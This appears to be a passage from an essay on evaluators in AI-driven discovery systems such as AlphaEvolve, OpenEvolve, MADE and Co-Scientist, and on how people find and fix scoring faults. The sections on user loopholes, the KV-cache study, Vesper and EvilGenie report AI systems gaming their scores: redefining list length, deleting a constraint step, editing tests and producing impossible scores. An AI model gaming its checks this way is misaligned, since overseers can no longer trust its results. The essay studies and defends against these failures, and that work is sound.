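This loosens the limit but doesn't remove it. Someone still has to choose the definitions before the search starts, along with a rule for which candidates count as different. If neither the scores nor the rule depends on gait, the archive can contain a hundred kinds of runner without favouring a natural gait in any of them. If an automatic rule makes the final choice among the surviving candidates, that rule is also part of the evaluator. A person making the choice can apply standards that were never in the search, but only to the candidates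 it kept.

A search selects candidates by their scores on the problems it uses, though the winners often work on other problems too. FunSearch's packing rules, for instance, had a bigger advantage on larger problems than on the small ones in the search. Such a result is good evidence that the score agreed with a wider goal, but the search would still have dropped a rule that was slightly worse on the small problems and far better on large ones. To learn whether a candidate transfers, people have to choose and apply a second test.

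### What the proposal model adds

Another objection is that language models supply good qualities that nobody has thought to measure. They have learned from a vast amount of human code and writing, so their programs often have sensible structure and readable names, and their reward functions often include precautions a human engineer would take. This is consistent with the argument, and there is now some evidence of how much the proposal model contributes.

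Oved and colleagues compared evolutionary search with independent sampling, in which the model writes each program from the task description alone. Both methods keep the program with the highest score. Earlier comparisons usually gave each method the same number of programs, which is unfair to independent sampling because evolutionary search uses more tokens per program. Its prompts contain earlier programs and get longer as the search goes on. With GPT-5 mini, each evolved program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for each independent sample.

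They therefore gave both methods the same number of tokens, which allowed roughly six times as many independent samples. They tested three evolutionary systems on five tasks, or 15 combinations. After they removed the exploits, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 11 combinations, and independent sampling was very slightly ahead in one. Evolution won by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On this problem, editing a good arrangement kept producing better ones.

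Evolution may add more with other models, longer runs or different problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar pattern on the two mathematical tasks, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three computing tasks, evolution did 6% to 59% better. On most of the GPT-5 mini tasks, independent sampling had nearly stopped improving at the largest budgets while evolution was still gaining, so longer runs might favour evolution. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did much worse at matrix multiplication and sphere arrangements when every prompt contained only the original program. Those problems may be more like Heilbronn, with a long series of possible improvements.

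Still, on many of the tasks, the proposal model could already produce most of what the search delivered, and the evaluator only had to select it. If the best program is one of the model's ordinary attempts, it will tend to have the good qualities those attempts usually have, including ones the evaluator doesn't measure. A long series of edits is more likely to lose these unmeasured qualities, because nothing in the selection protects them. Selection also works against any quality that lowers the score.

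The proposal model can also have bad habits. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) asked scientists to judge hypotheses about their own research, some drawn from their papers and others written by AI models. The models rarely suggested that an expected effect might be absent. A search can't select an option that its proposal model never writes, even if the evaluator would have given it the top score. Better models may write a wider range of candidates with better unmeasured qualities, which would improve the search results without a change of evaluator. But users would be relying on the model's habits for those qualities, and no score would show if the habits changed.

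### More goals become gradable

The range of goals that a computer can grade has grown quickly, especially in mathematics. In 2023, FunSearch could not handle theorem proving because there was no way to give proof attempts partial credit. By late 2026, AI systems were producing very long proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how its model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had proved it on paper in 1995. Anthropic reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem and occasionally commented on priorities. A team of Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. This avoids the problem of partial credit, because Lean can accept thousands of smaller results long before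 the main proof is finished.

According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them. Lean also accepted the 800 they didn't use, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether the result is needed. The agents chose their own intermediate goals on a scale that few people could manage, but those goals served to prove a theorem statement that people had written, much as Eureka's rewards serve to improve a supplied task score.

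The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went further because the conjecture, which has deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, written with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers confirmed within a day that it was correct. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools compared the theorem it proved with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers then verified the proof itself, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

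Programs could do almost all of this work, but they could not check that the formal statement was the right one. Experts in Lean and number theory had read Mathlib's version carefully to make sure that it expressed what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If they had got it wrong, every checker could have accepted a valid proof of a different theorem. In formal mathematics, people can therefore check that the evaluator matches the intended goal by reading a few lines, which is far easier than checking most simulators.

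But mathematicians want more from a proof than correctness. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Torres points out that the checks don't explain the proof, and reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled Claude's version himself and did not dispute that the proof is correct. But according to The Next Web, he said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. A search that scored proofs by whether Lean accepted them would give an illuminating proof and an incomprehensible one the same score.

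With laboratory tests, an evaluator can grade things that no program can settle alone. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, general-purpose models designed proteins using reasoning and code, and laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Binding is a good candidate for an evaluator because it is clear and measurable. For most medical purposes it is only an early criterion, because a protein that binds its target can still be toxic or do nothing useful in the body.

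*Conjecture Machines* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a case that shows the value of such tests. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis (scarring). He picked two drugs, and Co-Scientist, a Google system that generates and ranks hypotheses, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are far too few to compare the system with the expert, but neither Peltz's experience nor Co-Scientist's ranking was enough to identify the two that worked without the test.

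Laboratory tests are still slow. Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve's top-scoring candidates in fields such as materials science as leads rather than final results, because someone still has to make a promising catalyst and measure it. Automated laboratories can do some of this work, but they are expensive, suit only certain fields, and can't make cells grow faster.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited participants through online panels, so it may overrepresent frequent AI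 users. It also measured scientists' perceptions, not the number or quality of hypotheses waiting to be tested. Even so, the answers fit the general pattern that producing ideas has become easier much faster than running physical tests has.

A growing backlog makes it more important to decide what to test. Codreanu, interviewed in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), suggested scoring hypotheses on qualities such as feasibility, novelty and expected value. These qualities are difficult to weight because one hypothesis might be easy to test but add little to what is known, while another might be expensive and uncertain but potentially much more valuable. If a laboratory fixed the weights and had a search maximise the total score, the weights would become part of a new evaluator. About half of the surveyed scientists said that AI already encourages safer projects in their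 own work, and a formula that weighted feasibility heavily would strengthen that tendency.

For now, people make most of these choices, with some help from language models. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked it to propose research directions, but when developing a specific question, they typically supplied the question and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

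The selection argument doesn't require people to choose which theorems to prove or which proteins to test. A language model could propose them, and a search could select among its proposals. That search would need an evaluator that measures the value of a theorem or protein, and it could not replace that measure with a different one, just as Eureka could not replace speed with a different objective.

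## How people find and repair faults in the evaluator

The evaluator is a fixed target during a run because the search cannot change it, but people can change it between runs. When they see something wrong with the highest-scoring result, they rewrite the scoring code and start again. Whether the discovery system can change its own target therefore depends on whether these people count as part of it.

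### The AlphaEvolve user study

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes this kind of revision in detail. A Google DeepMind team spent nine months building a web interface for AlphaEvolve with colleagues, then gave it to 11 outside mathematicians for three months. The mathematicians were faculty and senior researchers at universities in the US and Europe, and some rarely wrote code. After a 45-minute introduction, they worked on their own problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability. They ran more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each, and the work led to several published papers.

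The team interviewed the participants after three or four weeks and saved the messages from a discussion channel the participants shared with AlphaEvolve's developers. It also logged the settings, scoring code and results of every experiment. Two researchers independently labelled the themes in the interviews and messages, then resolved their disagreements. These records are good evidence of what the users did, but weaker evidence that the interface helped them, because the study had no comparison group and the team was studying its own product. The participants had no strict limits on computing, so people with tighter limits might revise their evaluators less freely.

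To set up an AlphaEvolve experiment, a user typed a description of the problem, often a short one. An assistant model turned it into a fuller problem statement, a starting program and an evaluation function. The user could edit all three or ask the assistant for changes. The user then tried the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and looked at the scores and pictures of the result. A critic model compared the setup with a list of known reward hacks. After these checks, the user started the full run, which could take days and thousands of calls to a language model. AlphaEvolve could not modify the evaluation function during that run.

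A language model therefore wrote much of the scoring code in this study, but it did so before the search began, working from a person's description, and a person decided when the code was good enough. One participant said they would have got nowhere if they had had to write it themselves. A user's approval is a weak safeguard when they can't easily read the code, which makes the pictures and test runs more important. The assistant could also introduce faults. One participant complained that when asked to update one function, it sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code.

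Users didn't expect the first version to be right. One deliberately wrote a vague description because it was easier to see what the assistant guessed and then correct it. The log for another participant's problem shows a series of short runs, each with a modified setup, followed by runs lasting several days. During a run, users mostly checked the score curve and pictures of the best constructions, since the programs could be more than 1,000 lines long. They wanted to know whether a higher score came from an error, a lucky configuration or a new strategy. One user let a run continue after a good result to see whether simpler solutions would emerge.

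The team calls this process "intentmaking", meaning working out what you want by trying to get it. Users were learning about their mathematical problem and how AlphaEvolve behaves at the same time, and a disappointing run could be due to either the problem or the system.

### Partial credit for slicing a cube

In one exchange, a participant and a member of the AlphaEvolve team tried to fix a search that had stalled. The problem was apparently to slice every edge of an $n$-dimensional cube with as few flat cuts, or hyperplanes, as possible. An ordinary cube has 12 edges, and three planes through its centre, each parallel to a pair of faces, slice them all. The same method uses $n$ hyperplanes in $n$ dimensions. AlphaEvolve easily found a solution with $n$ hyperplanes and, after a hint from the participant, one with $n-1$. For fewer than $n-1$, it had no measure of whether a failed attempt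 was close to working.

The participant asked for partial scores, so that a score of 5.1 would mean six hyperplanes that were close to being five. The team member thought that five hyperplanes that sliced almost every edge might deserve a better score than six that each sliced an equal share. The participant then suggested counting the sliced edges, but warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing 100%. The team member's answer was to penalize each missed edge heavily.

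They didn't write down a formula, but a simple version would have the search minimise

$$k + p\,u$$

where $k$ is the number of hyperplanes, $u$ the number of missed edges and $p$ the penalty for each one. If $p$ is 0.1, five hyperplanes that miss two edges score 5.2 and beat a complete set of six. The search would then favour incomplete answers. If $p$ is greater than 1, an incomplete set can never have the best score. One extra hyperplane can always slice a missed edge, so completing the set adds at most $u$ to the score and removes $pu$.

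A high penalty can also make the search discard promising attempts. With $p=2$, five hyperplanes that miss three edges score 11, far worse than a complete set of six, even if a small adjustment would make them a record. The search has to keep such attempts for a while despite their scores. In the problem of spheres touching a central sphere, Georgiev and colleagues avoided this difficulty by fixing the number of spheres and scoring only how much the spheres overlapped, so that zero meant success. One could likewise fix the number of hyperplanes at five and count missed edges. But the participant's warning would still apply, because five hyperplanes that miss one edge may have no neighbour that covers every edge.

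All of these scores serve the same intended goal, which is to find the smallest set of hyperplanes that slices every edge. The participant already knew that goal and was looking for a score that would help a search reach it.

### Loopholes that users found

Reward hacking was a frequent problem in the study. One participant reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its length. If the scoring code uses length to measure a construction, such a list can return any number. Another participant said that runs that seemed to be going well often involved cheating.

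The critic model caught some common hacks before a run started, because the AlphaEvolve team had listed them in its prompt. New hacks still appeared during runs, and users had to find them, close the loopholes and restart. Participants found the critic helpful, but the study doesn't report how many hacks it caught or missed. Some other systems instead have a model screen candidates as the search produces them.

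### A memory limit that nobody checked

When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in the KV cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction rule saves memory by scoring the tokens and keeping only the results for those with the highest scores. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved such rules with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Their evaluator applied each rule and measured the model's accuracy on RULER, a benchmark that mostly tests finding information in long texts.

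In two of four runs, the best rule scored 95.6 on a test that required it to discard 88% of the cache, while the model scored 95.7 with nothing discarded. The group found this suspicious, checked which tokens the two rules had kept, and found that both had kept all of them. The proposal model had deleted the step that cuts the ranked list of tokens down to the permitted size, and the evaluator never counted the tokens that remained.

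The group added a check on the number of tokens and on whether each is valid and appears only once. A rule that fails this check is now invalid and gets no accuracy score. After the group restored the missing step, the two rules scored 68.2 and 27.0, well below the group's recommended rule, which scored 84.6.

The same loophole appeared in a longer run, by a different route. Comments in the starting file marked the list-cutting step as off limits, but OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention the boundary, and the software accepted edits that crossed it. By round 1,073, the search had found a genuine rule that scored 90.7 while discarding 83% of the cache. In round 1,264, a program without the list-cutting step scored about 96 and replaced it as the best. Poudel and colleagues propose that the software reject edits outside the permitted region, that the prompt state the limit, and that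 the evaluator detect rules that keep the whole cache.

The group had intended a memory limit from the start, so it only needed to add the limit to the evaluator. It noticed the omission because the scores almost exactly matched those of an uncompressed model. A rule that kept 20% of the tokens when the limit was 12% might have gained a few points without looking suspicious.

### Approximate scores and exact ones

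In mathematics, a loophole can come from the difference between a quantity and a computer's estimate of it. In their first problem, Georgiev and colleagues looked for a function whose smallest overlap with shifted copies of itself was as large as possible. Their scoring code estimated the overlap by numerical integration, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always produced a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score.

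Simple numerical integration estimates an area from the function's values at a limited number of points. Suppose the points between 0 and 1 are 0.01 apart, and a function equals 1 within 0.0001 of each point and 0 elsewhere. The estimated area is about 1, but the true area is about 0.02. The group says it would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, a restriction that led to improved bounds on several related problems. A program can integrate such functions exactly, so there are no gaps between sample points to exploit. A similar loophole arises when a function must be positive everywhere but the code checks it only at certain points.

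Exact scoring is usually slower. For one problem, the group tried both a fast scorer using rounded numbers and a slower, more reliable one using exact fractions. For the touching spheres, they accepted a total overlap below $10^{-20}$, then used a mathematical result to show that a truly valid arrangement existed nearby. In a problem about polynomials, they sampled each one at relatively few points during the search, then checked the winners at more points.

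Checking the winners more strictly prevents false results from being reported, but it can't recover any genuine solutions the search has already discarded because a loophole outscored them. The search lost the cache rule from round 1,073 this way.

A disappointing score can also reveal a mistake in what people believe. Georgiev and colleagues were studying an inequality with two adjustable constants for polynomials whose roots add up to zero. They thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants made the inequality always true. To confirm this, they used AlphaEvolve to search for polynomials that would rule out every other pair, and the score improved as the region of surviving pairs shrank. But some pairs outside the expected region survived. The scoring code was right, and the group realised from the polynomials AlphaEvolve had found that they hadn't fully taken into account the condition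 that the roots add up to zero. They then proposed two stronger inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

### What a rising score can hide

People who revise an evaluator need to know why a score went up. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs, each 100 rounds long, of four open-source systems on 16 tasks from mathematics and programming contests. They had a language model label every edit by type, and its labels agreed well with a researcher's on a sample of 200 edits.

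The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm were less common but more likely to raise the score, with odds about 1.5 times those of other edits. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were ones that an earlier edit had deleted from an ancestor of the program.

Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much of a gain came from adjusting numbers. They took programs from the middle of mathematics runs, kept their structure, and tuned their numerical settings with a standard optimisation method, using only 24 evaluations per program. Tuning matched or beat the run's final best score in 13 of the 15 cases they compared. In one version of the Heilbronn problem, the full run reached 0.521, while a tuned program from the same run reached 0.886. The later rounds had therefore added little that tuning couldn't provide. Earlier rounds may still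 have been essential, because they produced the programs that the group tuned.

The group also reran the prompts behind 36 record-setting programs, ten times each. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically scored about three quarters as high as the originals. The exact form of a winning program therefore depends partly on chance, so people should be careful about reading meaning into its details.

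For the programming contests, the group could compare scores on the public tests that guided the search with scores on the private tests that the contest organisers used for the final ranking. Both scores improved in only nine of 30 cases. On one problem, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, two of the four systems, both raised their public scores, but OpenEvolve's private rating rose by 1,606 points while ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610.

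### Who finds the new objective?

On one reading, revising the evaluator lets the process as a whole find new objectives. The mathematicians often couldn't specify what they wanted until they saw what their evaluators rewarded, and the searches revealed loopholes and mistaken beliefs that nobody had foreseen. Without those searches, people would have had much less reason to change anything. In the inequality problem, the clearest example, a search with a fixed evaluator led people to a question they hadn't been asking.

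On the other reading, the need for human revision shows that the automated part can't do this alone. The cache study provides the best evidence, because it reports scores for each version of the search. The first three versions differed mainly in their starting rules.

| Version | Share of cache discarded | Best RULER score | What the group changed next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12% | 76.9 | The starting rule |
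| 2 | 12% | 83.0 | The starting rule again |
| 3 | 12% | 83.6 | Let the rule take the user's question into account |
| 4 | 12% | 85.5 | The test, the available measurements and the starting rule |
| 5 | 83% | 91.4 | Nothing further |

Version 4 looked like progress until the group tested it at 83% compression, where it fell about 40 points behind existing methods. The group then switched the evaluator to that harder setting. They also reviewed the literature for better ways to measure a token's importance and wrote a new starting rule. That rule scored about 91.2 before the search changed it, and the search added only about 0.2.

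The group later ran the search four more times from the original starting rule, for 500 rounds each at the harder setting. The better measurements were available, but none of the best rules used the combination that had worked in version 5. The longer run found it briefly, after people had rewritten the starting file to make those measurements more prominent. The proposal model was fairly small, with 35 billion parameters, and a stronger one might need less help. Still, Poudel and colleagues say that their contribution is not autonomous discovery from any starting point.

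Changing the evaluator was not always enough either. The recommended rule did poorly on LongBench-v2, a benchmark of long-document understanding, so the group made that benchmark the evaluator and ran another 500 rounds, but the search never improved on its starting rule. The group suspects that the rule needs different information about each token, and that people would have to make this information available first.

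The second reading fits this evidence better. The decisive revisions relied on knowledge that the scores didn't contain, such as the memory limit or the difference between slicing 99% and 100% of the edges. Most of them also made the evaluator a better measure of a goal that people already had. The inequality problem led to a new question, but it is one case, and it was the mathematicians who recognised the question.

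The reviser doesn't have to be human. In the AlphaEvolve study, models drafted evaluators and looked for loopholes, and a model could also have noticed that a cache rule scored suspiciously close to no compression. But to do all of the revising, a model would need a basis for preferring one evaluator to another. If that basis were a score, the score would be a new fixed target. Otherwise, the result would depend on the model's own judgement of what people want.

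## Language-model judges as evaluators

A language-model judge lets people describe what they want in words instead of writing a formula for it. DiscoPOP's search already used one through MT-Bench, but only as a substitute for people's votes on chatbots. In principle, a search could use a judge to select for almost any quality someone can describe.

### The case for judges

The running humanoid is a good test of the idea. A judge could receive a video of each controller and an instruction such as "run upright, the way a healthy adult runs". Nobody would have to list the failures in advance, because a model trained on a great deal of material about people could give a duck walk a low score even if the instruction doesn't mention it.

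In the earlier notation, the evaluator becomes

$$E(A(f)) = J(d, A(f))$$

where $J$ is the judge and $d$ the description. To search for a different quality, people rewrite $d$, which may take a minute, and leave everything else alone. A reward for graceful running, which a search for speed would drop, could now win. So could a loss that makes a chatbot's explanations clearer.

Language-model judges also save people's time. REvolve needed 1,400 human judgements for one search, and a model can produce that many overnight. The judge can also explain each score, much as the person watching the humanoid did, and the proposal model can use the explanation in its next attempt.

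All of this depends on the judge's scores agreeing with the description. A language model asked to rate how natural a gait looks will return a number whether or not viewers would agree with it. In the simple model of a partly right score, the correlation $r$ measures how well the scores agree with the description, and people can learn $r$ only by comparing the judge with something else.

The risk from a wrong score depends on how the judge is used. A judge can give a second score alongside a scoring program's, screen out candidates that cheat, or replace the program.

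### A score beside the program's

AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al.) can add a language model's grade for a quality such as simplicity to its programmatic scores. Users can also set a minimum grade, and AlphaEvolve discards any program that falls below it.

When the judge's grade is added to the other scores, the search can trade them off, so a much simpler program can survive despite being slightly slower. Using the grade as a pass mark rules out such trade-offs, and a single wrong grade can permanently eliminate a good program. In both cases, the programmatic scores limit the harm from an overly generous judge, because an elegant program that gives wrong answers still fails its tests.

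Novikov and colleagues had not optimised AlphaEvolve for grading by language models. They preferred to run code because this largely avoids hallucinations, which lets evolution continue for many steps. They also suggested combining the two methods, with language models first commenting on high-level ideas and programs then scoring the resulting code.

Google Cloud's current guidance for AlphaEvolve users is firmer: "Don't offload score calculation to the LLM". Users should compute the score deterministically in their own code. The advice appears beside a recommendation to return both detailed and overall scores, so it may be mainly about the arithmetic. The same page allows estimates from random simulations, which also vary from run to run. But an LLM judge's grade can vary for reasons that are harder to control, such as the wording of a comment in the code.

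### Screening out programs that cheat

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that resembles AlphaEvolve but uses coding agents that can run and debug a program before submitting it. After a program gets its score, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. A program that the second agent flags cannot become a parent.

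They tested Vesper on the standard problem of placing 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. AlphaEvolve had reached a total of 2.6358. Each row below compares two runs with screening and two without, all with a budget of 40 million tokens. In some runs the agents could also look up earlier attempts in a database.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Programs flagged, average per run | Best score with screening | Highest raw score without screening | Best score of 3 or less without screening |
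| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 92 of 568 | 2.63110 | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 26 of 338 | 2.63599 | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0 of 87 | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0 of 101 | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

A score of 10 billion must be false. The circles' total area cannot exceed the area of the square, so the sum of the 26 radii is at most $\sqrt{26/\pi}$, or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues therefore ignored any score above 3 when reporting results from the unscreened runs.

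That simple cap did as well as the judge or better in all four comparisons, although the false programs had been allowed to become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues write that screening helped GPT-5.2-Codex, but their best scores don't support this. Screening also used tokens, and with GPT-5.2-Codex the screened runs produced about a quarter fewer programs. With only two runs in each condition, the smaller differences may be chance.

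The paper also concludes that more capable models cheat more. All the cheating flags came from GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, and the paper reports no human check of them, so the exact rates are uncertain. The raw scores still support a difference between the models, because only the larger one produced impossible scores.

A language-model judge is more useful when a false score looks plausible. A cap on scores would not have caught the cache rules that in fact kept every token, but a model reading the code could have noticed the missing step.

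*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared language-model judges with human reviewers. Coding agents attempted 154 hard problems from programming contests, each in a folder that contained the problem, some of the tests and the script that ran them. The agents could edit all of these files, so they could copy the expected answers into their programs or change the tests. The researchers withheld 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem. A judge then received the problem and the final code and classified the code as reward hacking, a legitimate attempt, or a heuristic, meaning a shortcut that works for many cases but doesn't solve the general problem.

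The group tested seven judges on 308 submissions from two of the agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Human reviewers had confirmed 12 cases for the judges to find. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 missed none and wrongly flagged one legitimate program with an adjustable setting. GPT-4.1 and a version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases. GPT-5 made four more errors on the few problems with faulty or overly strict tests, where the right label was often debatable.

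Held-out tests added little. Fourteen submissions from three agents passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest programs that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's heuristics passed all the tests, including the held-out ones. A failed held-out test is good evidence that a program is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the agent cheated.

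Twelve is a small number of cases, and people reviewed only the submissions that some method had flagged, plus a sample of the rest, so a trick that fooled every method could have gone unnoticed. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues point out that another group found judges much less accurate on large codebases. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a false-alarm rate of 4.6% on more complex tasks, compared with about 1% in *EvilGenie*. The agents in *EvilGenie* also had not gone through a long search that kept whatever the judge accepted.

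### MADE and the judge as the only evaluator

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, entirely removed the objective scoring program, which they call an "oracle". Their system, MADE (Multi-Agent Decomposed Evolution), evolves software, text and charts rather than reward functions or losses, but the same kind of language-model judge could score what a candidate objective produces.

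MADE starts by having a model split the user's request into yes-or-no requirements. For a chart, these might include "Is the chart a scatter plot?" and "Does the title exist?" A creator model then writes four attempts. The system runs any code to get the finished product, and the judge marks each requirement as met or not. With $k$ requirements, and $v_i$ equal to 1 if the attempt meets requirement $i$ and 0 otherwise, the attempt's fitness is

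$$g(v) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i$$

The judge also writes comments on what is missing. The best attempt is kept unchanged, and the creator revises the top two, following the comments, to produce new attempts. This continues for three rounds, or until an attempt meets every requirement. OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano was the creator, and the more capable GPT-4o was the judge. A search involves about a dozen attempts, compared with about a million in FunSearch.

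The table gives the results on all four benchmarks. The starting figure for DevAI comes from the best of the first four attempts, while the other three use a single direct answer by a model.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Start | MADE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DevAI (building AI software) | Requirements met, if their prerequisites are too | 48.49% | 61.92% |
| DevAI | Tasks fully solved | 3.64% | 1.82% |
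| BigGen (reasoning, planning and other abilities) | Average score from 1 to 5 | 4.28 | 4.90 |
| InfoBench, hard set (detailed instructions) | Answers that meet every constraint | 72% | 95% |
| InfoBench, easy set | Answers that meet every constraint | 87% | 98% |
| MatPlotBench (drawing charts) | Similarity to a reference chart, out of 100 | 46.20 | 59.85 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that automated search can move from "computable metrics" to "describable qualities". The gains are large for such small searches but support this conclusion less than they first appear to.

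The percentages of solved tasks on DevAI are consistent with a benchmark of 55 tasks, so MADE went from two solved tasks to one. GPT-Pilot, the best of the three existing systems in the comparison, met only 39.89% of the requirements but solved three tasks. A difference of one or two tasks could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that meeting more requirements led to more finished software.

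The lost task is also puzzling. MADE keeps its best attempt and stops when one meets every requirement, so a solved task should stay solved. Perhaps the judge marked the same program differently a second time, or the two figures come from separate runs. The paper doesn't explain this or say who marked the final programs. It also describes the requirements both as defined in advance and as written by a model, so the search may have used the benchmark's own marking list.

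MADE selected answers that its judge agent rated highly, then used the same judge's ratings as its BigGen scores. Selection alone can raise such scores. If four equally good answers get scores that vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest score will be about 0.3 above the average. The revised answers may well have been better, but it is unclear how much of the rise from 4.28 to 4.90 came from selection.

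The judge agent also scored MatPlotBench, but there it compared each chart with a reference image. The reference makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also makes the benchmark less like the tasks MADE is meant for, which have no correct answer. When the group removed the judge's comments and passed on only the numbers, the score fell to 54.30, so the comments accounted for about two fifths of the gain. The whole process cost about 17 times as much as a single answer.

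The most impressive result is on InfoBench. Judges' common preference for longer answers can't explain it, because the average length on the hard set fell slightly, from 2,025 characters to 1,987. The paper doesn't mention an independent grader for this result either.

Zhao and colleagues tested the judge's consistency by having it score the same charts repeatedly with extra randomness, and also after adding noise to the images. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, single scores reached 0.895 and 0.933. The reported statistics imply that each test used only about 15 charts. A good evaluator must be consistent, but a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time.

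MADE removed the programmatic evaluator from the search, and the search still produced higher scores. But many of the requirements have clear right answers that don't depend on taste. For example, a program could check whether a chart has a title. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about qualities such as elegance or humour, for which a judge would be most valuable.

An independent measurement would show how much of each gain was real. For software, the group could run the first and final programs on tests that neither the creator nor the judge had seen. For text, people could compare direct and evolved answers without knowing which was which, as REvolve's fresh evaluators did with robot clips. A different language model could also help, though less if it shared the first judge's errors. To check whether the rounds of revision added anything, the group could have the creator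 write a dozen separate answers, let the judge pick one, and compare it with the evolved answer.

### Ranking scientific hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist uses a language model to judge hypotheses that no program could score. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of Gemini agents that propose, review and revise hypotheses for a research goal. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in a tournament and gives each an Elo rating. For the leading hypotheses, it simulates a debate between scientists before picking a winner. Another agent writes new versions of the leaders, which also enter the tournament.

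Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are not based on independent ground truth. Unlike the MADE group, they also collected several kinds of outside evidence.

Biomedical experts set 11 goals and ranked the outputs of four AI systems on each. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best. Ranking at random would give each system an average of 2.5, and with 11 goals a difference this small could easily be chance. Gottweis and colleagues say larger studies are needed.

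Tests with known answers are more informative about the reviews. The reviewing agent gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a correct answer got a better review than an incorrect one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These tests used an older and smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so current models may do better.

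The strongest evidence came from laboratory tests. In the main study, Co-Scientist searched for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five drugs from its top 30 suggestions, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. The group then asked for drugs that nobody had linked to this cancer in earlier laboratory work. Experts chose the top three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect.

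Even KIRA6 was a mixed success. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, while halving the growth of non-cancerous control cells took 180 nanomolar. But two other types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose that worked on them would also harm the control cells. Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. The drugs strengthened one another's effects in five of them when tested on one type of leukaemia cell, and in three when tested on a second type.

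These results are valuable because no judge could influence them. Pravastatin was among the top 30 suggestions and the oncologists also picked it, but it had little or no effect on the cells. But the results don't show how good the ranking is, because the laboratory tested only highly ranked drugs that experts had also approved. Running the same tests on some low-ranked drugs would show whether higher-ranked drugs are more likely to succeed.

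### Reward functions that models score

Several groups have applied judges to Eureka's original problem of writing rewards for robots. Lee and colleagues explain that Eureka's training record can look much the same for two quite different failures, so GPT-4 can't tell from the numbers alone what went wrong. A model that processes video can describe the difference.

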